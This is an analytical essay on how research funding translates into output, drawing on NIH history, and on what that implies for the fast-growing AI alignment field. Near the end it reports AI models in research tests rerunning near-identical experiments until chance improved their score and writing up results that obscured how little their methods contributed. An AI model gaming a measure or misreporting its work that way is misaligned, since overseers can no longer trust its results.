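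Access to shared machines can still be uneven. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources and used about three quarters of the computing time. These proportions imply that, on average, they used only about a quarter more time each than users elsewhere. The concentration therefore comes mostly from who uses the machines at all, so capping each user's share would do little to reduce it.

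The programmes' achievements are harder to assess. NSF (2025) planned an evaluation of the NAIRR pilot for fiscal year 2026, but the usual public figures count projects and users and don't show what the compute added to their research. Programmes that score applicants could compare those who narrowly won an allocation with those who narrowly missed one, as economists have done with NIH grants. They would need to record whether those who missed out found compute elsewhere, switched to a smaller question or gave up.

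### Open models and paid access

Researchers can also download open-weight models that others have trained, run them on their own hardware, examine their internal workings and train them further. Meta's Llama models were the most widely used in the papers that Hao and colleagues collected. A group with four GPUs can study a model that it could not have trained, but only if the developer chooses to release it. Studying a finished model also does not show how it would have turned out with different training data.

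With closed models, researchers pay the company for each use and need no GPUs of their own. This lets small groups test the strongest systems, although they usually cannot see inside them. GPU counts also become less informative because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a paper that relies on a closed model may depend on an enormous amount of computation while reporting no hardware.

Companies and universities give some academics free access. Anthropic, for example, announced 10,000 free or discounted places for scientific research groups. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten access programmes, most of them run by AI companies, and found that seven reported no measure of use or results. Lavinda, a chemist, also described winning a 25-person workspace and asking the university for permission to use it, which its policy required even for free AI tools. The university had not decided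 after 18 days. One case cannot show how common such delays are, but a programme that measures success by the number of awards would still count this award as a success.

### Where compute is the bottleneck

Compute limits research when researchers have a specific experiment in mind but can't run it. Pretraining is the clearest example. When OpenAI released CLIP, a model that links images and text, in 2021, researchers credited much of its success to its training objective. Controlled experiments later showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought. Khandelwal and colleagues put the delay in learning this at three years, and argue that the field settled on one approach too early because so few groups could afford to test the alternatives. Research on how models change with size, and on training across thousands of GPUs, is limited in the same way, and the minimum compute it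 requires is rising.

A lack of people or ideas is more likely than a lack of hardware to limit work on finished models, such as testing their abilities, adapting them to new tasks or building datasets. Between 70% and 80% of the academics in the 2024 survey used their GPUs to adapt models, run them or train small ones. More hardware would mostly let these groups wait less and repeat experiments more often, although many groups still lack the memory to study the largest open models. Theoretical work often needs no GPUs.

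Two thirds of those academics rated their satisfaction with their institution's compute at three out of five or lower. This is only limited evidence that compute is a bottleneck, because almost anyone would accept free GPUs. A funder would learn more by offering groups a choice between money for a new researcher and the same amount for compute. Their choices may change as AI agents do more of the programming and run more of the experiments, since a group could then buy compute to do some of the work it now hires people to do.

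## What happens when a whole field's budget rises quickly

When a whole field's budget grows, the money can pay for new laboratories instead of larger ones. The field's output is then limited by how many people can run a laboratory and how many problems are worth working on.

Suppose a field has 100 equally able laboratories with b = 0.5, and its budget doubles.

| Use of the new money | Rise in the field's output |
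|---|---|
| Larger grants for the existing laboratories | 41% |
| 100 new laboratories, half as able, with the same budget as the old ones | 50% |
| The same newcomers, with the total divided in the best way (4 to 1) | 58% |
| 100 new laboratories, equally able | 100% |

When a field's budget doubles, the new money can go to larger grants for existing laboratories or to newcomers who each get the same budget as an existing laboratory. If a laboratory's output is proportional to its budget raised to the power b, funding newcomers produces more when they are more than 2^b − 1 times as able as existing investigators. That threshold is 41% at b = 0.5 and 68% at b = 0.75, so newcomers who are half as able are a better use of the money in the first case but not in the second.

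This example assumes that 100 new leaders are ready to start. Training them takes years, so when a budget rises fast, some of the money may go into higher pay instead. The example also assumes that laboratories don't affect one another, but they duplicate and build on each other's work.

### Duplicated work

Economists call duplication the "stepping on toes" effect. They usually model it with an equation for how fast technology improves:

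growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is the number of researchers, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. If λ is below 1, researchers working at the same time get in each other's way, for example by racing to the same result. If β is above 0, progress gets harder as the easier ideas run out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how AI might speed up technological progress, sets λ at 3/4, following earlier work by Bloom and colleagues.

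If 100 researchers in a field produce 100 results a year and λ = 0.75, 400 researchers would produce 283, or 0.71 each, and the last one hired would add only 0.53. Over four years, the original 100 researchers would produce 400 results with the same amount of labour (ignoring β). Doing the work in one year instead of four therefore yields 29% fewer results, which a funder in a hurry might accept.

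The effect of β builds up over time. Bloom and colleagues estimated β at 3.1 for the whole economy between 1930 and 2015, assuming λ was 1. The ratio λ/β determines the long-run result. With these values, a permanent fourfold increase in researchers would eventually leave technology 56% more advanced than it would otherwise have been. A young field may have more easy problems left than the economy as a whole, in which case it would gain more.

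The value of 3/4 is an assumption, and the true penalty could be larger. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, cites a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly strong diminishing returns to additional research input. If results rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers instead of a power of it, going from 100 to 400 researchers would increase results by only 30%.

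Duplicated work reduces the gains from a bigger budget further, on top of any shortage of researchers. If doubling the budget raises effective research labour by only 60%, because pay rises and the new recruits are weaker, then at λ = 0.75 the field's output rises by 42%.

### Fields and single universities

The best-known estimates for whole fields are more encouraging. Adams and Griliches (1998), in *Research Productivity in a System of Universities*, compared research spending with papers and citations in eight fields of American science during the 1980s. They found that in most fields, papers and citations grew at about the same rate as spending, which implies constant returns. Mathematics and agriculture departed from this pattern in opposite directions. But for individual universities within a field, returns diminished in nearly every case.

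Both results can be true if researchers use what other universities discover. Suppose a university's output is proportional to its own funding to the power 0.6 multiplied by the whole field's funding to the power 0.4. If one small university doubles its budget, its output rises by 52%, but if every university doubles its budget, each one's output doubles. A comparison between universities would miss the effect of the field's total funding, because that total is the same for all of them.

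Adams and Griliches also suggest that bad data could contribute to the gap. A grant recorded under the wrong university distorts the figures for two universities but not the field's total. Such errors flatten the measured slope for universities, as they do for laboratories. The study's abstracts don't report how much of the gap each explanation accounts for. This matters to funders because only the first explanation means that money spent at one university helps the others.

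Knowledge from one field can also benefit others. Azoulay, Li and colleagues found that about half of the extra patents from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one NIH had funded (summarised in Myers 2024, *The Economics of Science*). Counting only a field's own output would miss these benefits.

*The Growing Allocative Inefficiency of the U.S. Higher Education Sector* (Adams and Clemmons, 2006) again found diminishing returns at single universities. The finding of constant returns for fields is less secure, because two series can grow at similar rates over a decade without one causing the other. It also provides little evidence about what happens when a budget jumps.

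### The doubling of NIH's budget

NIH's budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) puts the increase at 66% after adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research. Growth then fell to 3% in 2004 and to zero by 2007, so inflation cut the budget's real value by about 11%.

The table adds up their figures for new and previously funded applicants for R01s and equivalent grants.

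| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 17,139 | 20,027 | 22,946 |
| Applications | 20,483 | 24,702 | 29,221 |
| Awards | 6,327 | 7,450 | 6,061 |
| Success rate | 31% | 30% | 21% |

Five years of rapid budget growth did not raise the success rate, because applications rose slightly faster than awards. By 2006 NIH was making fewer of these awards than before its budget doubled, although the budget was still about 50% larger in real terms.

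This was partly because grants had become larger. The average new R01 rose from $217,348 in 1997 to $345,426 in 2003, while the number of new R01s rose by 30%. After a rough adjustment for inflation, about half of the extra money for new R01s went into making them larger, and the laboratory studies suggest that this is where returns are lowest. NIH also favoured applicants it had funded before. Awards to them rose by 20% between 1998 and 2003, while awards to first-time applicants rose by 11%.

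The number of postdocs in biology grew by 18%, and much of the increase came from foreign-born PhDs, about half of whom had trained outside the United States. Immigration can quickly relieve a shortage of junior researchers, but it helps less with a shortage of laboratory leaders, and the number of principal investigators barely changed.

### Did the doubling produce more papers?

In *Is the NIH budget saturated?* (2007), Sachs, a physiologist at the University at Buffalo, looked for a jump in the number of American biomedical papers and did not find one. Sachs counted papers in Web of Science by keyword. For "neuron", the number from American laboratories grew by 2.9% a year from 1996 to 1999 and by 3.6% a year from 1999 to 2005. Searches for "biology", "RNA", "DNA" and "disease" gave similar results.

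At those rates, the United States published about 4% more neuron papers in 2005 than it would have on the earlier trend. NIH's 2003 budget was nearly 50% above its own earlier trend, after adjusting for general inflation. These figures imply an elasticity of about 0.1.

That is probably too low. The laboratories had other funders too, so their total budgets rose by less than NIH's did. Sachs argued that any delay between funding and papers would have to be longer than ten years to explain the result, but the data end only two years after the doubling ended, and NIH-funded laboratories have tended to publish most of the extra papers in the third year after the money arrives. The rest of the world is also a poor comparison, because Chinese output was growing by about 40% a year for unrelated reasons.

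Freeman and Van Reenen also struggled to find a clear effect. Biology and medicine took a growing share of the country's basic research budget, but their share of American scientific articles did not rise between 1995 and 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen note that most scientists believe the doubling sped up discovery, and that it could have improved the quality of papers without increasing their number. Without a comparison group, the evidence can't establish what effect the doubling had, but it makes a large, rapid rise in the number of papers unlikely.

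### When the growth stopped

Researchers reacted to the squeeze by applying more often. In 2003, 51% of the winners of new R01s had succeeded with their original proposal. By 2007 only 28% had, and the rest had spent additional months revising and resubmitting. Laboratories came under pressure to cut staff, and NIH's own laboratories lost 9% of their principal investigators. The economist Adam Jaffe concluded in *Double research funding?* that the surge had hurt American life scientists. (NIGMS later introduced its MIRA awards partly to give laboratories steadier support.)

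Larger grants don't necessarily reduce the time scientists spend on applications. Between 1997 and 2006, the National Science Foundation raised its average award by 72%, partly so that scientists would write fewer proposals. But the number of proposals grew by 58% while the number of awards grew by only 13%, so the success rate fell from 30% to 21%. The typical winner submitted 2.2 proposals per award, up from 1.7.

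Freeman and Van Reenen explain the crash with the accelerator model, which economists devised for investment in factories and machines. The number of recruits a field needs depends on both its size and its growth rate. Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists and 5% leave each year, so it needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size. To reach 1,500 scientists in five years, it must take on 150 people in the first year and 170 in the fifth. If growth then stops, it needs only 75 in the sixth. More than half of the openings disappear while the field is at its largest, and people who trained during the boom miss out.

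Spreading the same growth over ten years would reduce the peak to about 120 recruits a year. It would also save money if doubling the pace of growth more than doubles yearly adjustment costs, such as setting up laboratories and training staff. If those costs rise with the square of the yearly increase, halving the pace halves their total.

But with gradual growth, the field in this example would have 12,750 scientist-years over the decade instead of 14,000, or 9% fewer. Gradual growth is therefore better only if the adjustment costs it avoids are larger than that loss and the work isn't urgent. Freeman and Van Reenen think NIH got less science from its surge than it would have from a steadier rise, although they say only that the data are consistent with this. They suggest that universities put part of each grant into a stabilisation fund to support laboratories when growth slows.

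### Paying scientists to change topic

A field can also grow by attracting established scientists from other fields. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates what this costs by studying NIH's requests for applications, which set aside money for a chosen topic. NIH staff often use these requests to fund topics that scientists have neglected.

Myers treated roughly 140,000 scientists as potential applicants and paired them with the requests, which gave about 20 million pairs. For each pair, a text-matching algorithm scored how similar the request was to the scientist's earlier papers, with more weight on rare topics. Myers then estimated how the chance of applying depended on that similarity, the money available and the number of competitors the scientist could expect. The average chance of applying was about 1 in 1,800 per pair.

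Similarity mattered far more than money. A scientist would give up one standard deviation of similarity only for about four times the funding. An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year. In 2003, $1 million would have paid for almost three average new R01s. One standard deviation is a fairly small change of subject. For someone who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and testing one against the monkey relative of HIV.

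NIH's targeted awards were 8% to 9% larger than comparable ordinary grants, or 12% to 22% larger when Myers compared awards to the same scientist, far short of four times as large. These smaller increases were enough because most applicants already did similar research. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times as large an effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile.

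The estimate is for scientists who already have a line of research, so it shouldn't be applied to students. An established biologist may own machines that cost over $100,000 each and has years of specialised knowledge to lose. A student choosing a first topic has neither, so a growing field can probably recruit students far more cheaply, provided it can wait for them to finish their training. The requests were also one-off competitions, and a scientist might switch for less if the money looked permanent.

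Once scientists took targeted money, it worked about as well as other grants. Myers compared winners and losers, using each application's distance from the funding cutoff to isolate the effect of the grant. Both targeted and ordinary grants raised the average impact factor of the journals a scientist published in by about 7%. The scientists who pursued targeted grants also appeared to be more productive, perhaps enough to offset the higher cost. The shift in topic may not last. Dinerstein (2019), in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, reports that in the draft, winning a targeted grant raised publications by 16% to 24%, but many scientists returned to their old interests when the grant ended.

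### Crowded fields

More money may also make a field so large that its members can't keep up with new papers. Chu and Evans analysed 90 million papers in 241 subjects for *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021). They argue that readers with too much to read fall back on famous papers, and that when many new ideas appear at once, none gets enough attention to spread.

The table gives their estimates for fields of different sizes, using the disruption index described earlier. The last row multiplies the share of highly disruptive papers by the number of papers.

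| Papers published in the field each year | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a positive disruption score | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| Papers in the top 5% for disruption | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Number of papers in that top 5% | 88 | 360 | 600 |

Larger fields produce more highly disruptive papers, but the number grows much more slowly than the field does. A field with 100 times as many papers has only about 7 times as many highly disruptive ones. Most of the shortfall occurs at the top of the range, where going from 10,000 papers to 100,000 raises the number of highly disruptive papers by only two thirds.

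The leading papers also become harder to displace. In a field with 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers correlates at 0.25 with the next year's ranking, compared with 0.74 in a field with 100,000. In electrical engineering, the less-cited half of papers received 44% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and just over 20% when it published 100,000.

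Some of the fall in disruption may come from the index itself. If papers in larger fields have longer reference lists, their scores will be lower for the reason that Huang and Xie gave in the dispute over team size. The citation shares and rankings don't have this problem. A field's age is another possible cause, since a new field may try many directions before it settles on a few central papers and grows around them. Chu and Evans found that size mattered even after adjusting for time, but they could not rule out this explanation.

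For a field that publishes a few hundred papers a year, crowding is not a good reason to turn down money. Even when a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, about half have positive disruption scores and the list of most-cited papers changes a great deal from year to year. Crowding would begin to matter if a field of that size grew tenfold. The exception is a small specialty that shares journals and conferences with a very large field, because its papers compete for the same readers' attention.

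## What the evidence implies for large sums in AI alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The field is small, and its funding is growing much faster than its workforce. Unless new teams form quickly, most of the extra money will go into larger grants for existing teams, where the laboratory studies found the lowest returns.

### People and money in 2026

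By a rough count, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, at around 70 organisations. Another 500 or so worked on policy and other non-technical questions. These figures don't separate alignment from other safety problems, such as misuse, and they probably miss many university researchers. Two leading machine learning conferences accepted about 1,000 safety papers in 2026, and only about one in six had an identifiable link to a specialised safety organisation or funder.

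The leading AI companies employ few safety researchers. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of Olson's (2026) column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, gives a count of about 373 out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is about 3.4%, but the share is very approximate because it is unclear who counts as working on safety.

Most of the known money comes from philanthropy. The table uses estimates from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

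| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
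| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1,852 million |

The total includes work on policy and training, and counts some money twice because these funders also give to one another. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is especially uncertain because the foundation had not published a list of its safety grants by November. Just over half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving puts its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion in 2026.

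Government programmes are much smaller. The UK AI Security Institute's *Alignment Project* awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Some of that money came from companies and charities, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expects to offer other academic grants.

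Coefficient Giving made the largest single grant, $160 million, to Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. The grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project's first round and nearly 9% of the philanthropic total expected for 2026, though Resolution will presumably spend it over several years.

Philanthropic funding commitments are set to more than triple in a year, while the technical workforce has been growing by about 21% a year. If the number of teams grows at that rate and b is 0.5, output will only double. Spending will rise more slowly than commitments, which gives the number of teams some time to catch up.

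*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes a possible next wave of $40 billion a year, which depends on two AI companies going public. Anthropic has since done so, according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026). The $40 billion would be about 50% more than NIH spent on all its research project grants in 2025. Even if only a tenth of it went to AI safety, the field's philanthropic funding would triple again.

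### A field without a paradigm?

Alignment researchers often call their field preparadigmatic. The term goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who used "paradigm" to mean the shared problems, methods and standards that let scientists build on one another's work. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools each start from their own foundations, as in the study of light before Newton.

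Resolution similarly says it is pursuing several lines of research at once because it knows of none in its part of the field that is "highly likely to succeed individually". In one, researchers are seeking mathematical guarantees that a training method will converge on safe behaviour. In another, they are trying to explain how neural networks learn, so that developers can predict how a model will behave outside its tests.

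The label is harder to apply to the research inside AI companies. Their standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it. Resolution says that safety research at these companies "has collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. This is nearly the opposite of a field divided into rival schools that cannot agree on a method. A company researcher could reasonably say that the field has a paradigm and is making progress within it. A theorist who doubts that these methods will work on systems far more capable than people would answer that the agreement is premature.

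The dispute matters to funders because, without agreed standards of progress, nobody can measure b for alignment research or be confident about which proposals are best. Reviewers disagree a lot even in machine learning as a whole, where results are easier to compare. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes tests in 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of review. If alignment reviewers agree even less, a funder has more reason to support several approaches.

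### Ten times the money

The table compares three ways of spending ten times the field's current budget, with b at 0.5 and current output set at 1. The last column assumes that results rise with total research effort to the power 0.75, the exponent used earlier for whole fields to allow for duplicated work.

| Use of the money | Output | Output with duplication |
|---|---|---|
| Same laboratories, ten times the budget each | 3.2 | 2.4 |
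| Ten times as many laboratories, newcomers half as productive | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Ten times as many laboratories, newcomers equally productive | 10 | 5.6 |

At b = 0.5, funding new laboratories produces more output even if they are only a quarter as productive as existing ones. But at b = 0.75, giving all the money to existing laboratories multiplies output by 5.6 before accounting for duplication, slightly more than funding new laboratories that are half as productive. The Canadian estimates for papers range from about 0.4 to above 0.8, which is too wide a range to determine which value to use, even for biology and chemistry.

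The table also assumes that the new laboratories are ready at once. Suppose instead that they are half as productive and need two years before they produce anything, while the existing laboratories can use the extra money immediately. Ignoring duplication, the existing laboratories are then ahead for almost four years, until the newcomers' larger numbers make up for their late start. If the newcomers are equally productive but still need the two years, they catch up after about two years and eight months.

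Tenfold growth would probably take longer than that, because someone has to train the new leaders. If each leader can train another every two years, the number of leaders doubles every two years and grows tenfold in almost seven. At the technical workforce's recent growth rate of 21% a year, tenfold growth would take twelve years.

The calculation also wrongly treats all output as equally useful. Ten times as many papers would not mean ten times as much progress if most of them improved methods that fail on more capable systems. A single result that held up on such systems could be more useful than all of those papers.

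### Many small grants

The argument for small grants is strongest when funders can't tell which approach will work. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that "we need independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announces the company's contribution to the Alignment Project, likewise argues for ideas that researchers can pursue outside the leading labs.

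Small grants are already common. Manifund reports that BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has made 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million, nearly all of it in 2026. Another programme, grantmaking.ai, gave 33 of its 581 applicants about $30,000 each. The low success rate suggests unmet demand for such grants, although reviewers screened out a quarter of the applications and endorsed only 91.

There are too few researchers to absorb the whole $1.85 billion budget in small grants. It would fund about 61,000 grants of $30,000, more than fifty for every person in the 2025 count. Even at the Alignment Project's average of about £450,000, it would pay for roughly 3,000 projects a year. But funders can make both small and large grants, because small ones cost so little. BlueDot's total is less than 6% of the grant to Resolution.

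### A few strong teams with compute

Resolution plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to bring several theoretical approaches together in one organisation. It argues that some costs are nearly the same for a small team as for a large one. For example, AI companies might share their most advanced models only with outside researchers who have very good security, and a single security system can protect many projects. This fixed-cost argument for larger laboratories is more convincing here than for equipment that separate groups could share.

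Resolution also expects findings in one of its research areas to help work in the others. One group might discover which stages of training most affect a model's later behaviour, and another might work out what behaviour to aim for. People in the same building can exchange ideas every day, while separate organisations that do so every six months would have only six exchanges if only three years remain.

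Compute is the other reason to concentrate money, since the typical academic group has only four GPUs. Resolution wants to pay for AI agents and small and medium-sized experiments, but plans no large training runs. Coefficient Giving is also encouraging its strongest grantees to ask for larger compute budgets. It has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a lab that studies how to control AI systems even if they are misaligned.

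The main objection is that a large new organisation may grow by taking people from other alignment teams. If a researcher would produce 1 unit of progress a year in a small team and 1.3 at Resolution, moving there would add 1.3 units to Resolution's annual output but only 0.3 to the field's. Resolution acknowledges that it will compete for the same scarce people.

Resolution's structure may avoid some of the problems of a single oversized laboratory. Several research directors will choose their own topics and staff, which makes it more like a university department than one PI's group. Larger universities usually do well for their size, unlike larger laboratories. But all the directors report to Irving, and Coefficient Giving is the only funder so far, so their projects may share blind spots that independent teams would not.

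The terms of the grant offer some protection against spending too much too soon. According to Resolution, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute it needs. This limits waste if Resolution can't find enough good people. The $52 million does not depend on whether the research is succeeding, a condition that would be much harder to write into a grant.

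### People before money

Funders and researchers mostly say that people are now scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving writes that "there are more promising projects than there are people to work on them", and says its impact is limited mainly by its own lack of staff time. Resolution says one bottleneck is a "shortage of experienced researchers" to join founding teams. But Lisa Beckers, who runs a smaller German fund, said that "we need more people working on AI safety, and more independent capital", according to Manifund.

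AI alignment research is mainly short of experienced people. Between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows are likely to finish AI safety training programmes in 2026, about twice the number of people counted in the field's whole workforce a year earlier. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. But new researchers need mentors, and a mentor who takes on ten of them has little time left for research. Funding experienced research managers may therefore do more good than funding another round of fellowships.

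Individual organisations have little reason to solve this problem, because if one spends two years training a researcher, another can hire that person. Resolution doesn't plan to recruit people who need substantial mentoring, and admits that this may reduce their opportunities. A funder that supports the whole field benefits wherever the trainee ends up working, so it has more reason to pay for the training.

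Established scientists could also switch from other fields, although Myers's study of NIH suggests that getting scientists to move to a distant field is very expensive. The cheapest recruits are probably machine learning researchers who already publish some safety papers. In a more ambitious effort, Coefficient Giving is providing an initial $10 million for the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to establish an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Mathematicians may be easier to attract than biologists because they would not have to give up laboratory equipment.

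### Spending while there is time

The argument for funding alignment research quickly is that its results may be useful only if they arrive before the AI systems they concern. Coefficient Giving thinks AI that transforms society could arrive within the next few years. It approved the first grant for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation, and Resolution's $160 million took six weeks. A funder with such a short deadline should accept more duplicated work than one with decades.

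Coefficient Giving points out that organisations need time to hire and plan, so "resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years". This is also a reason to start training people immediately, because anyone who needs two years of preparation will be ready too late if the money comes near the deadline. In the tenfold example, larger grants to existing teams produce more over three years, but new teams produce more over five. A funder unsure which period is right should probably fund both.

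A rapid increase in funding is dangerous because it may end suddenly, as it did at NIH. Many donors to alignment research made their money from AI companies or have invested in AI. Chen asks how likely those companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported a 10% estimate from the AI model Claude but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that losing funding might matter less after such a crash, presumably because AI progress would also slow. That is true of the most urgent work, but laboratories would still have to lay off researchers just when there was more time to make use of them.

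NIH's experience suggests keeping some money in reserve and making grants that last several years. Coefficient Giving has recommended $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI, which is roughly tripling its capacity. A commitment like this protects staff only if the funder can still pay when share prices fall.

### AI agents as research labour

In biomedicine, extra money for a laboratory mostly goes to hiring people, whom the PI has to train and supervise. An alignment laboratory can add AI agents within minutes, without recruiting anyone. If the agents also needed little supervision, b could be much higher for an alignment laboratory than for a biology laboratory. But somebody has to check the agents' work, and the time this takes could also limit what extra money achieves.

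AI agents are most useful when a computer can score the result. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, working with either the model Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be larger.

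AI agents have also succeeded in a trial on alignment research itself. Kirgis and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues (2026), in which agents looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker model's supervision, a problem similar to people overseeing an AI system more capable than themselves. The agents outperformed humans in a limited comparison, but they could measure each attempt by the strong model's performance, and much alignment research has no comparable measure.

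Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished AI papers, six days, $3,000 of model use and money for GPUs. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing the research. They also left more than half of the model budget unspent, even though their instructions encouraged them to use it. The return on a bigger budget would probably have been close to zero in this case.

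*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test with a clear measure of success. Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups obscured how little their methods contributed, so the researchers had to check every result.

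The return on money spent on AI agents depends heavily on how quickly people can detect mistakes. Suppose a laboratory leader has 20 hours a week to check the agents' results. If each check takes four hours, the leader can check five results a week, and buying agents that produce a sixth adds nothing reliable. If better tools cut each check to half an hour, the leader can check 40.

Weak checks can also fill a field with false results. Suppose agents produce 100 results, of which 10 are sound, and a quick test accepts all the sound ones and a fifth of the others. Only 36% of the 28 accepted results are then sound. A second test of the same quality would raise that to 74% if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Resolution hopes that theory and experiments can serve as two such tests, but it doubts that automation will work in time, because mistakes are hard to catch in work that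 depends on a researcher's judgement. It cites *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, on these dangers.

Newer models are better, but they still need experienced researchers. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Ho and Whitfill, also writing for Epoch AI, argue that estimates of how much vastly more AI labour would speed up AI research rest on shaky data, and call for experiments. An alignment funder could run one by giving some teams money for agents and others the same amount for staff, then asking outside experts to judge the results without knowing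 which kind of funding each team received.

### What carries over from biomedicine

The findings about people and careers are the most likely to carry over to AI alignment. New leaders take years to train in any field, and junior staff leave when funding is interrupted. If a field grows rapidly and then stops growing, it is left with too many trainees. The distinction between average and marginal returns also applies, so a team's excellent record with $5 million does not show what it would do with another $50 million.

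Reviewers' scores probably also predict later results only weakly in alignment research, because reviewers there have fewer established methods to judge proposals by. This supports funding a variety of approaches, but it doesn't require every grant to be small.

The NIH dollar thresholds do not carry over to alignment research. NIH's curves bend at roughly $400,000 to $1 million a year because of what biology laboratories cost and how they publish. An alignment theorist may need far less, while a team that trains models or runs thousands of agents may achieve nothing with that amount. The estimates of b are also based on counts of papers and citations, which are poor measures of whether a method will keep a future AI system safe.

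The NIH studies comparing applicants who narrowly won grants with those who narrowly missed them may understate the effect of a grant in alignment research, because the rejected NIH applicants seem to have found other money. Coefficient Giving provides more than half of the field's philanthropic funding, so an alignment researcher it rejects has fewer other funders to apply to. Rejection may therefore be more likely to end the project, although AI companies may hire some of the researchers.

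Alignment research also depends on a few companies using its results. A biomedical discovery can help patients years later in hospitals with no connection to the researcher, but an alignment method has to reach the developers of the most capable systems before they build them. Resolution says that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how those developers train their models. A funder that paid only for more research could double the field's output without affecting the most capable systems.
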